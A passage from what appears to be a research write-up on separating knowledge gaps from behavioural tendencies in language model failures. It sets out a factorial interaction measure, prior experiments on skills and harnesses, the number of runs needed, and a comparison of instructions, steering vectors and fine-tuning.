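The combined condition shows whether the changes depend on each other. If S is the success rate in each condition, the interaction is

S(both) − S(fact only) − S(tendency only) + S(neither)

Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of a group of tasks with no repair, 15% when given the missing fact, 20% when its tendency is changed, and 70% with both repairs. Using both adds 60 points, which is 45 more than the sum of their separate gains of 5 and 10. This interaction of 45 points means that most of the improvement requires both repairs.

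Two experiments have already done parts of this test. The experiment on tool privileges had all four conditions but compared whole sets of scenarios instead of selected failures. The SimpleQA experiment comes closer, since Qwen failed to answer 285 of the 300 questions correctly without help, but each condition ran only once.

Jin and colleagues also calculated this interaction for skills and harnesses, in 21,948 combinations of a task, a model and a skill. In 2.35% of them, neither change alone helped by more than five points, but the two together did. In 6.46%, the combination did worse than a useful change on its own. The calculation included tasks that the models could already do, so mixed failures could be more common among the tasks they failed. Skills and harnesses are poor substitutes for facts and tendencies, because either can both supply information and change behaviour.

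Classifying single failures this way would take many runs. If the true success rate is around 30%, ten runs per condition give a standard error of about 14 points for each rate and 20 points for the difference between two. With 100 runs per condition, the standard error of the difference is still about 6 points. Grouping failures with the same suspected cause would take fewer runs of each, if the groups are fixed before anyone sees the results.

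The same design could compare instructions, steering vectors and fine-tuning as ways of changing a tendency. A developer could apply each to the same failures, with and without supplying the missing fact to the model. The fine-tuning examples and the prompts used to make the vector would have to leave out that fact.
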